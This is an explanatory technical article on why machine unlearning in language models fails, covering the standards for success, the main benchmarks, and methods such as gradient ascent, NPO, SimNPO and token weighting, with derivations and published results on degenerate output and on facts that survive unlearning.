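# How Machine Unlearning Fails in Language Models: Degenerate Output and Retained Facts

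## What unlearning should achieve and the two ways it fails

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Researchers first took it up to protect privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and many researchers read it as also covering models trained on that data, though that reading is open to dispute. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, would also like to remove copyrighted novels, news articles, and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

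Unlearning commonly fails in one of two ways. The model may keep the fact, so that a differently worded question or a little more training brings it back. Or the model may produce degenerate output, meaning text that is repetitive, empty or incoherent. A model can fail in both ways at once, and telling the cases apart takes some care, because a model that produces degenerate output also fails to state the fact, even if it has kept it.

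### How a language model holds a fact

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far, and these probabilities sum to one. Multiplying them along the answer gives the probability of the whole answer. In the notation of Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, with $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts):

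$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y^i \mid x, y^{<i})$$

Software then turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Jorunn Vik is an invented novelist born in Bergen. After enough training on texts about her, a model might give "Bergen" a probability of 0.97 following the words "Jorunn Vik was born in" (the figures for Vik are made up, here and below). If unlearning lowers that to 0.02, the lost 0.95 must go to other words, because the probabilities must still sum to one. If it goes to "Oslo", the model gives a fluent wrong answer. If it goes to the opening of "Norway's second-largest city", the model still states the fact, worded differently. If it goes to "always", and at the next step to "always" again, the output is nonsense.

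A database would hold Vik's birthplace in one cell of one row, and deleting the row would end the matter. Nothing in a language model corresponds to that cell. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can cleanly locate a training example in a model's weights and delete it. Each weight takes part in a great many predictions, so a change that lowers "Bergen" in this sentence can also shift answers about other Norwegian writers, or about other people's birthplaces. The fact may have many origins as well. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, note that a model's memory of one fact may come from several training texts, and they compare finding them all to looking for a needle in a haystack. (Model editing, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a particular fact, has to start from some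 estimate of which weights matter most.)

### The standard of success

The forget set contains the texts or questions whose content the model should lose, and the retain set contains those on which it should behave as before. The natural standard for success is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write this down for training data $D$, a forget set $F$ and a retain set $R = D \setminus F$. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the spread of possible results, $\mathcal{L}$, for the unlearned model $\Theta'$ and for the retrained reference $\Theta_R$:

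$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The distance can be between weights or between behaviours, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. One demanding version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a single record may affect a result. For every set $S$ of possible outcomes it requires

$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

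and the same with the two models swapped. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make the models harder to tell apart, and at zero the two distributions coincide.

A model can meet this standard and still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. Vik has a Norwegian name, so a model that has never read about her might still sometimes guess Bergen. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the unlearned model should answer correctly wherever the retrained reference does. Unlearning should remove only the additional knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

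A fact is therefore removed if it is no easier to recover from the unlearned model than from the retrained reference. It is retained if some question, measurement or small change to the weights can still draw it out. It is suppressed if the model retains it but no longer states it when asked in the usual way. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, and reports growing evidence that many methods intended for removal may in practice only suppress.

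Using the retrained reference itself is difficult because training a large model takes enormous computing resources and deletion requests don't arrive all at once. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people whose requests come 31 days apart when the law allows 30 days for each, so the developer cannot wait and handle them together. Retraining also requires someone to find every relevant text. Researchers do build retrained references, but mostly in small experiments, for comparison.

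Adjacent knowledge is outside the forget set but in the same domain, and the model should keep it. For Vik, this would include other Norwegian novelists and Bergen. In hazardous domains, the line between what to forget and what to keep is less clear. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, mention Botox, which is both a migraine treatment and a bioweapons concern.

### Removing documents and removing a concept

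Developers use "unlearning" for two goals that can require opposite actions. One is to undo the influence of particular documents, and the other is to remove a concept or capability, whichever documents it came from.

A measure of memorization that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work shows the difference. For a training example $i$ with question $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, it is the probability that a model gets the answer right after training on all the data, minus the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example:

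$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

Suppose a hundred articles mention that Vik comes from Bergen, and the publisher of one of them asks for its deletion. The other ninety-nine still state the fact, so that article has almost no influence on the model's answer about her birthplace, and the developer should leave the answer alone. If Vik herself wants her birthplace removed, the right reference is a model trained without any of the hundred articles, and matching it takes a large change. The developer may hold only a handful of those articles, in which case the method has to generalize from them to the rest.

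The two position papers on this question define "unlearning" in opposite ways. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve it for deleting a precisely specified set of data, and would call most other uses suppression, editing or alignment. Triantafillou and colleagues call the deletion of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept. The disagreement is partly over labels, but both groups want authors to state which reference model they are aiming for, and that seems right. A concept often has no clear boundary, and the training set doesn't determine one, so someone has to decide what the model should forget. For example, Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital.

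A test that suits one unlearning goal can mislead when applied to another. A membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data, is a sensible check after a privacy request. It proves little about whether a model has lost weapons knowledge, because the model could show no trace of the papers in the forget set and still have the same knowledge from others. Bogen and colleagues observe that even if every copyrighted picture of Spiderman were removed from the training data, a model could still draw something that looks like Spiderman.

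### Four benchmarks and three scores

Most of the evidence comes from four public test sets.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, on details such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs. They briefly trained existing models on all of it, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the facts have no other source, so removing the documents is the same as removing the concept. The retrained reference also takes little compute, since it is the same starting model given the same brief training on only the remaining authors. TOFU's main measure, forget quality, scores how closely a model's answer probabilities on the forget set match those of the reference. This control makes the test less realistic, because in practice facts have many sources and models learn them over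 a much longer training run.

MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses real text and has two halves. The first consists of BBC news articles from after August 2023, randomly divided into a forget set, a retain set and a hold-out set that the model never trains on. In the second, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is a fan-written encyclopedia about them, so this half directly tests whether the model keeps adjacent knowledge. MUSE also supplies a retrained reference model.

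*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge so that the public test would not serve as a manual. An unlearning method does well if the model's accuracy falls on these questions but holds up on general exams. The target is a capability, and there is no model retrained without the hazardous knowledge to compare against.

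RWKU tests whether models can forget 200 famous people. Jin and colleagues give the unlearning method only each person's name, with no forget texts or retain texts. They then test the model with 13,131 questions about the targets, more than half of them adversarial, and 11,379 about neighbours, meaning related people and things that the model should still know about. RWKU has no retrained reference model either. A good result on WMDP or RWKU can therefore show that a model has stopped producing certain answers, but not that it matches a model that never had the knowledge.

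Three scores recur in all this work:

- Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, $\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)$, and it is low when the model finds a text predictable.
- ROUGE measures word overlap between a reply and a reference answer; the common version, ROUGE-L, counts words that reappear in the same order.
- Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the correct option, so blind guessing among four options gives about 25%.

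Unlearning should not aim to bring the last two to zero. Before any training on TOFU, Meta's Llama-2-7B already had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on the questions, presumably because a plausible answer shares much of its wording with the true one. After training, its score was 0.98.

### Five replies to one question

Suppose a developer has tried to unlearn Vik and now asks the model where she was born. The reply could be any of these:

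- "Jorunn Vik was born in Bergen."
- "always always always always always"
- "I do not know where Jorunn Vik was born."
- "Jorunn Vik was born in Aarhus."
- A refusal or a wrong city at first, and then "Bergen" when the developer asks which city was the novelist's first home.

Published experiments have produced outputs similar to all five. The repeated "always" is an actual output that Li and colleagues got from a small Llama model when they asked about the professions of a TOFU author's parents. They had applied gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the forget set. Maini and colleagues show an answer that starts as a normal sentence and ends in "running running running". They also trained models to reply with about a hundred phrasings of "I do not know the answer".

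*Cascade* (2026) systematically tests whether a model's reply changes with the wording of the prompt. It asks the model about each of 400 TOFU facts in eleven prompts: the original question, a paraphrase, and three each of indirect questions, partial clues and explicit attempts at extraction. Sometimes reading the reply to the original question is enough to see that the model has retained the fact. Li and colleagues asked a model after unlearning which language a TOFU author writes in. The original answer was a full sentence naming English, and the new one was "She mainly writes in English." The fact was intact, but ROUGE had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20.

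### Two questions, four outcomes

Whether the output is coherent and whether the fact is still in the model are separate questions. Crossing them gives four outcomes.

| | Fact removed | Fact retained |
|---|---|---|
| **Output coherent** | Success. The model refuses or names Aarhus, and no test recovers Bergen better than from the retrained reference. | The model names Bergen at once, or refuses or names Aarhus and then gives Bergen after rephrasing. |
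| **Output degenerate** | The model repeats "always", and no test recovers Bergen better than from the retrained reference. | The model repeats "always", and Bergen comes back after brief further training on other material. |

A reply usually settles only one of two questions, whether the model's output is coherent and whether it retains the fact. Some evaluations measure both. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) scores leakage and the plausibility of replies separately, and *Less is More* (2026) scores both fluency and verbatim recall. In the latter's comparison, near-zero recall could accompany blank or nonsense replies.

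Not everyone accepts that the bottom row is a failure. *BLADE* (2026) deliberately makes the model uncertain about the forget set, which sometimes produces non-linguistic tokens. The paper defends this output because gibberish shows readers that the knowledge is missing, whereas a plausible wrong answer may mislead them, and because software can replace the gibberish with "I don't know". The model's answers on the retain set stay coherent, so this is topic-limited degeneration, where output breaks down only when the input touches the forget set's subject. It is much less serious than general collapse, which affects all or most inputs. Maini and colleagues saw general collapse after as few as two passes through the forget set, with the model also producing gibberish on questions about real authors and world facts.

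*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) disagrees with *BLADE* and accepts fluent false answers, because a model that never saw the facts also makes things up. This is the better argument if the standard is the retrained reference, since a model that had never read about Vik would still answer in sentences. Gibberish that appears only when someone mentions Vik also reveals that information about her was deleted. For this reason, Lee and colleagues count an abnormally high loss on the forget set as a privacy leak and call it over-unlearning. A stock refusal would reveal the same thing if the model gave it only for Vik. *BLADE*'s argument is much stronger for weapons knowledge, where the deletion is no secret.

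Refusals and wrong cities don't establish removal either. A model can learn to answer "I do not know" to one kind of question and still retain the fact. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that existing methods suppress the output while the model's internal representations keep the underlying knowledge. A model that names the wrong city may also retain the right one. Suppose it now gives "Aarhus" a probability of 0.40 and the correct answer, "Bergen", 0.35. Greedy decoding will produce Aarhus every time, so the fact will look gone, but ten sampled answers will include Bergen at least once with probability $1 - 0.65^{10}$, or about 99%. A retrained reference might also produce Bergen occasionally, so the model's rate has to be compared with the reference's rate rather than with zero.

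Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found models that appear to fail on both counts, as in the bottom right of the table, though the two failures may seem contradictory. They sent two open models a series of unlearning requests, between 6 and 100 in a run. With gradient ascent, and with a method that trains on random labels, some settings made accuracy collapse on both the forget set and the retain set. Brief further training then restored accuracy on both. Rephrased prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) and worked examples recovered nothing from the collapsed models, so tests that leave the weights unchanged can miss what a broken model retains.

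How much this proves about retained facts depends on what the further training contained. Some runs used the forget set itself, which shows the model the answers again, so we can't tell whether a fact survived or the model has just relearned it. Training on retain data or unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly, and this is better evidence that facts survived. But Xu and colleagues measured accuracy over collections such as paper abstracts, computer code and mathematics problems, so part of the recovery may be the return of general ability. They also found settings in which nothing restored performance, so a collapsed checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) could belong in either column of the bottom row.

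## Raising the loss on the forget set

The simplest way to make a language model unlearn a text is to run its training in reverse. In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, the negative log-probability of each next token in the text. Gradient ascent computes the same adjustments but applies them with the opposite sign, so the text becomes less probable.

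Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied this to passages that a model had memorized. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ they maximized

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The researchers used GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights. They counted a 200-token passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never trained on. The larger models lost little or nothing on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks, and on one benchmark the best runs gained 8 to 10 percentage points. But general performance fell substantially when the researchers tried to make a model forget many passages at once. Working through the passages in chunks gave better results.

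Later experiments showed that this damage was no accident of the set-up. The cause lies in the derivative of the loss.

### A push that never fades

For each candidate token $k$ the model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If $c$ is the correct token, the loss is $-\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivatives are

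$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_c} = -(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_j} = p_j \quad (j \neq c)$$

Gradient descent therefore pushes the correct token's logit up in proportion to $1-p_c$, and gradient ascent pushes it down by the same amount. For example, if the correct token after "Jorunn Vik was born in" is "Bergen", the downward push is 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9, 0.9 when it is 0.1, and 0.999 when it is 0.001.

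In ordinary training, this factor makes learning settle, because the push shrinks as the correct token becomes more probable. When training raises the loss instead, the push is small while the model gives the fact a high probability, then grows to nearly full strength once the fact has almost vanished from the output, and stays there. Suppose each step now lowers the logit by about 1. The probability of "Bergen" falls from 0.001 to 0.00037 and then to 0.00014, while the loss climbs from 6.9 to 7.9 to 8.9. Nobody reading the model's replies would notice the change, because it already almost never produced "Bergen", but its weights are still moving. The loss has no maximum, so the process continues until the developer stops it.

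*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the effect of raising the loss in a simple classifier. The gradient for an example the classifier has already unlearned keeps a constant size, so the model's distance from its starting point can grow linearly with the number of steps.

Each weight affects many predictions, so continuing to lower the probability of "Bergen" keeps disturbing the others too. Most of the forget set is also ordinary language. The sentence about Vik contains one token that carries the fact and several, such as "was" and "in", that are needed in text on any subject. Plain gradient ascent penalizes every token in the answer, including these. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, call them structural tokens and argue that penalizing them removes none of the targeted knowledge but risks damaging the model's general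 command of language.

The derivative for the other tokens shows that gradient ascent raises each of them in proportion to its current probability, so whichever alternative is already ahead gains the most. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that the lost probability may simply move to one other token, leaving the model as confident as before. This may partly explain loops such as "always always always", though the winning token also depends on how the shared weights shift.

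Zhang and colleagues observed the collapse on TOFU, with 5% of the invented authors as the forget set. The model's utility, meaning its performance on everything it should keep, quickly fell to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, because the model came close to the retrained reference and then moved past it. After that, it produced gibberish. The early success of Jang and colleagues is consistent with this, since they made only a few updates.

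Stopping early can leave the model able to reproduce the answers it was meant to forget. In a comparison by Zhai and colleagues on the same 5% split, a Llama-2-7B model after gradient ascent still predicted 92% of the tokens in the original answers, given the preceding tokens, compared with 67% for the retrained reference. Its fluency score had already dropped from 0.86 to 0.74, so the run had begun to damage the model's language before removing the answers.

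### Adding a retain term

An obvious remedy is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. This method, gradient difference, minimizes

$$R(\theta) - \rho F(\theta)$$

where $R$ is the loss on the retain set, $F$ is the loss on the forget set and $\rho$ sets how hard to push. If a step makes the model worse at retain texts, their probabilities fall, and the ordinary $1-p$ factor then produces a stronger push to restore them. Structural tokens get some protection as well, because they occur in the retain set too.

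But $F$ still has no maximum, and the push against "Bergen" approaches full strength as the word's probability approaches zero. The retain term counteracts this push only on weights that also affect the loss on the retain texts.

Results vary a great deal between models. Zhai and colleagues measured a fluency score of 0.23 for Llama-2-7B after gradient difference, and its utility fell from 0.63 to 0.36, so the damage went well beyond the forget set. Llama-3.1-8B kept a fluency of 0.80 with the same method and split. Results also depend on the size of the forget set. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured utility as word overlap with the correct answers on questions that the model should still answer. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.85 after forgetting 1% of the TOFU authors and 0.46 after forgetting 5%.

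### Slowing the push: NPO and SimNPO

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the runaway itself. It derives from a way of training chatbots on pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats the answers in the forget set as rejected replies and does without preferred ones. Let $p$ be the model's current probability for an answer, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning gives it. (NPO papers call this copy the reference model, but it has nothing to do with the retrained reference.) The loss, averaged over the forget set, is

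$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$w = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

When unlearning starts, $p$ equals $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the weight is 1. The weight shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. The table applies this to a one-token answer whose probability starts at 0.9. The push is the weight times $1-p$.

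| Probability $p$ | Gradient ascent: push | NPO, $\beta=1$: weight | NPO, $\beta=1$: push | NPO, $\beta=0.1$: weight | NPO, $\beta=0.1$: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With $\beta = 1$, the push has almost disappeared by the time the model has forgotten the fact. With $\beta = 0.1$, most of it remains, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero. Small values are common in practice, and Kim and colleagues searched between 0.05 and 0.5 on TOFU. The push can still fade at these values because $p$ is the probability of the whole answer, which falls much further than the probability of a single token. If an answer has 20 tokens and the probability of each falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the ratio $p/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is $(1/9)^{20}$.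 Raised to the power 0.1, that is $1/81$, and the weight is about 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does. Roughly, once $p$ is small, the weight makes each step lower $\log p$ by an amount proportional to $(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})^{\beta}$, so the steps shrink as $p$ falls. After $t$ steps, the total drop grows like $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log t$, compared with $t$ under gradient ascent.

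NPO leaves models much more coherent. Zhai and colleagues measured a fluency of 0.81 for Llama-2-7B after NPO with a retain term, against 0.23 after gradient difference. Zhang and colleagues also found that NPO gave more sensible answers, and they reported the first reasonable results for forgetting half of TOFU or more.

NPO still has the wrong target, however. Its loss is lowest when the answer's probability is zero, whereas the retrained reference might still give "Bergen" 0.05. The loss doesn't keep the probability from falling below 0.05 or specify what the model should say instead. The model can also be damaged even though it drifts more slowly. Kim and colleagues found that NPO's utility on Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.78 with 1% of the authors in the forget set to 0.46 with 10%, while its forget quality rounded to zero. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test, with 1 as the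 best score, and reported values can differ widely between laboratories. For NPO on Llama-3.1-8B and the 5% split, Zhai and colleagues report 0.63, and Kim and colleagues report an average of 0.24 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

Fan and colleagues object to NPO's use of a frozen copy. NPO measures progress by how far each answer's probability has moved from its starting value, however high or low that value was. If the model initially gives Vik's birthplace a probability of 0.9 and her father's profession only 0.1, NPO starts both at weight 1, although the second fact needs hardly any unlearning. Because every weight starts at 1, NPO also begins as plain gradient ascent.

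Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the frozen copy and divides the log-probability by the answer's length $|y|$:

$$-\frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|} \log p - \delta\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\delta$ is an optional margin, often zero. With one-token answers and $\beta = 1$, the starting weights are now 0.95 for the birthplace and 0.18 for the profession, so training concentrates on the more strongly memorized fact. Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO came closer than NPO to the retrained reference on strongly memorized TOFU answers. Zhai and colleagues found no overall advantage on Llama-2-7B, where SimNPO scored 0.47 for forget quality and NPO scored 0.63, though SimNPO's answers were more fluent.

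### How the fact survives

All four methods can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving the fact easy to extract. Their losses act on the tokens of one particular answer, and on each token only in the context of the tokens before it. Training against "The author's full name is Hina Ameen" lowers the probability of "Hina" after "The author's full name is", but doesn't directly change its probability after other openings.

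In one example, Kim and colleagues asked several unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for the name of a TOFU author who writes on geology and was born in Karachi. The retrained reference model made up a name, "Anaya Jehangir". The SimNPO model opened its sentence differently from the original answer but still gave the full name, "Hina Ameen". The NPO model gave "HinaAmeen", without the space, and the gradient difference model gave "Hinaameer Ameen". The losses had changed the wording, and in two cases the spelling, but a reader would still learn the name.

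In another example, though, when asked about a Tokyo-born author named Takashi Nakamura, the NPO and SimNPO models both answered "Hiroshi Saito", exactly as the retrained reference did. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to show the strengths of their own method, so we can't tell from them how often the name survives. But a wider test also suggests that facts can survive unlearning. When the researchers gave the models TOFU's rephrased versions of the forget questions, NPO's forget quality fell from 0.24 to 0.06 and SimNPO's from 0.04 to zero.

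NPO's weight can make this worse, because it depends on the probability of the whole answer. Suppose that in the 20-token answer above, with $\beta = 0.1$, the 19 tokens of ordinary wording fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.1 while the one token that carries the fact stays at 0.9. The weight drops to about 0.03, nearly as low as if that token had fallen too. The loss then has little further effect on this answer, even though the model has unlearned only one way of phrasing it.

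Some evidence also shows where in the model the fact is. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a vector of numbers called a hidden state. Kim and colleagues ran the retrained reference on forget questions and replaced its hidden state at one layer with that of a model that could answer them. On its own, the reference predicted 61% of the answer tokens, presumably because much of any answer is predictable wording. With a hidden state from a late enough layer, it predicted all of them. The reference had never learned these facts, so they must already have been in the transplanted hidden state, and the later layers only had to turn them into output tokens.

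Training on an output loss can therefore succeed by disrupting this last stage while leaving the earlier one intact. Kim and colleagues suggest that output-level methods damage general ability in this way. However, the experiment used hidden states from a model before unlearning, so it shows only that such a failure is possible. Determining whether NPO causes it would require measurements inside the unlearned models.

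Kim and colleagues built a method called TULIP on this finding. They apply the model's own output matrix to the hidden state at every layer to find where each answer token first becomes readable and stays so. They then train the hidden state at that layer to be perpendicular to the token's output vector, and use a retain term to hold other hidden states in place. On Llama-3.1-8B and the 5% split, this gave a forget quality of 0.89 on the original questions and 0.81 on the rephrased ones, with a utility of 0.94. The result was still fragile, since rounding the weights to four bits cut forget quality to 0.30.

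### Equal loss, different outputs

A loss computed only on the original answer also doesn't depend on where the probability removed from that answer goes, so models that behave very differently can have the same loss.

Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, tested this with small networks that recognize handwritten digits. They made each network forget 200 random images and tuned six gradient-based methods until the loss on those images matched that of a retrained network, at about 0.17. The networks classified 90% to 97% of the forgotten images correctly, depending on the method, compared with 94% for the retrained network. The divergence between their output probabilities and the retrained network's varied by a factor of two across methods.

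The differences were much larger when the networks had to forget every image of one digit. Four methods reached almost the same loss, between 4.37 and 4.40, and none of the four networks recognized the digit any more. Yet the typical distance between their logits and those of the retrained network ranged from 0.009 for SimNPO to 0.51 for a variant of gradient difference that removes directions important to the retain set. SimNPO came closest because its weights fell to about 0.0001 with its default $\beta$ of 2.5, which switched the forget term off. NPO's weights stayed large at its default of 0.1. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two $\beta$ values, each method behaved as the other had before.

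The paper also derives how far gradient difference ends up from the retrained reference. The simplest case has a single weight $\theta$. Let the retain loss be $\tfrac{h}{2}(\theta-\theta_r)^2$, which is lowest at the retrained reference $\theta_r$, and let the forget set be one example with input $u$, correct output $y$ and loss $\tfrac{1}{2n}(u\theta - y)^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Write $e = u\theta_r - y$ for the reference's own error on that example. Setting the derivative of $R - \rho F$ to zero gives

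$$u\theta - u\theta_r = \frac{x}{1-x}\, e, \qquad x = \frac{\rho u^2}{nh}$$

The fraction $x/(1-x)$ comes from a feedback loop. Moving the model away from the correct output increases the error, and the larger error then pushes the model harder, moving it further away. The successive contributions $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on add up to $x/(1-x)$.

With many weights and examples the numbers become matrices, but the structure is the same. For any set of test inputs $X_a$, Zhao and colleagues obtain

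$$X_a\theta_{\mathrm{GD}} - X_a\theta_r = \frac{\rho}{n} K_{af}\left(I - \frac{\rho}{n}K_{ff}\right)^{-1} e_f$$

Here $\theta_{\mathrm{GD}}$ is the result of gradient difference and $e_f$ lists the retrained reference's errors on the forget set. The matrix $K_{ff}$ measures how distinctive the forget examples are once the retain data is taken into account, and $K_{af}$ measures how strongly changes aimed at them carry over to the test inputs. With $x$ now defined as $\tfrac{\rho}{n}$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K_{ff}$, the size of the gap is at most

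$$\frac{\rho}{n} \cdot \frac{\lVert K_{af}\rVert\,\lVert e_f\rVert}{1-x}$$

The factor $1/(1-x)$ is 2 at $x = 0.5$, 10 at $x = 0.9$ and 100 at $x = 0.99$. A small increase in $\rho$, meant to make the model forget more thoroughly, may therefore barely change its outputs or push them far from where they should be, depending on how close $x$ already is to 1. In the one-weight case, the objective has no minimum once $x$ reaches 1, and the loss diverges as it does under pure gradient ascent, despite the retain term.

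At $\rho = 0$ the gap vanishes, because with no forget term the method trains only on the retain set until it reaches the retrained reference. Developers add the forget term because training for that long is impractical. The term moves the model quickly, but not towards the retrained reference.

These formulas are exact only for linear regression. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues extend them with an approximation that is valid near the retrained reference. On the digit networks and a small image classifier, the predicted and actual gaps on the forget set had correlations between 0.89 and 0.98 for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, but the predicted sizes were less accurate. The test runs also started at the retrained reference. In a check on one digit network, a run that started from the original model settled at a point the formula did not describe. For a Llama model with 1.2 billion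 weights on TOFU, scores based on the theory gave some indication of which retain examples unlearning would disturb most, with rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49, but they did no better than simpler measures and couldn't predict the size of the gap. The theory is good evidence that a retain term can fail abruptly, but developers can't yet use it to choose a safe $\rho$ for a language model.

### Label smoothing and token weighting

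Repairs from 2025 and 2026 change either what the model learns while it forgets or which tokens it forgets.

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each forget text with several harmless texts on similar subjects. Label smoothing usually means training a classifier on slightly blurred targets, such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of 1, 0 and 0. Here it spreads the training signal over the group of $K$ texts. The forget text gets a coefficient of $-(1-\tfrac{K-1}{K}r)$ and each harmless text gets $-\tfrac{r}{K}$, where a negative coefficient means unlearning and a positive one means learning. At $r = 0$ the method is plain gradient ascent. A negative $r$ teaches the model the harmless texts and also pushes harder against the forget text. The harmless texts shift the direction of each update away from pure ascent, which should limit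 the drift.

On TOFU, the measured benefit of label smoothing was uneven. For OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.05 to as much as 0.40, while utility fell slightly from 0.49 to 0.47. For Llama-2-7B, forget quality never exceeded the 0.007 of plain gradient ascent, and utility rose from 0.599 to at most 0.606. These scores don't measure coherence directly. The forget set was only 1% of the authors, and at that size plain gradient ascent left Llama-2-7B with a ROUGE score of 0.92 on the retain set. Because plain gradient ascent caused no collapse, the experiment provides little evidence about whether label smoothing would prevent one.

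Token weighting addresses the problem of structural tokens. Each token $t$ in a forget text gets a weight $z_t$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its forget loss. Ideally, "Bergen" gets 1 and "was" gets 0. Yüce and colleagues learn these weights during unlearning. Their method favors tokens that the model can lose without getting worse at retain texts, because those tokens probably belong to the fact. A linear function of the hidden state computes each weight, and a fixed budget stops the method from selecting every token or none. They report a better balance between forgetting and retention on TOFU and on RWKU, the benchmark of real people. They also report that the learned weights match the fact-bearing words more closely than those of earlier methods.

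Zhai and colleagues select tokens more narrowly still. Their method, PALU, has another language model mark the sensitive words and then acts only on the first few tokens of each marked span. At those positions it takes the $K$ tokens that the original model ranked highest and pulls their logits towards a common value $c$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(z_i - c)^2$$

The gradient on each logit is proportional to $z_i - c$, so it falls to zero when the logit reaches the target $c$. This keeps the logits from diverging. A separate term keeps the model's predictions for ordinary words close to what they were.

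Their comparison on the 5% split of TOFU includes a fluency score, which makes it the most direct evidence here about coherence. It also includes TPO, an earlier method that selects tokens.

| Model or method | Llama-2-7B: fluency | Llama-2-7B: forget quality | Llama-3.1-8B: fluency | Llama-3.1-8B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.86 | near 0 | 0.85 | near 0 |
| Retrained reference | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
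| Gradient ascent | 0.74 | near 0 | 0.82 | near 0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| NPO | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| SimNPO | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| TPO | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| PALU | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

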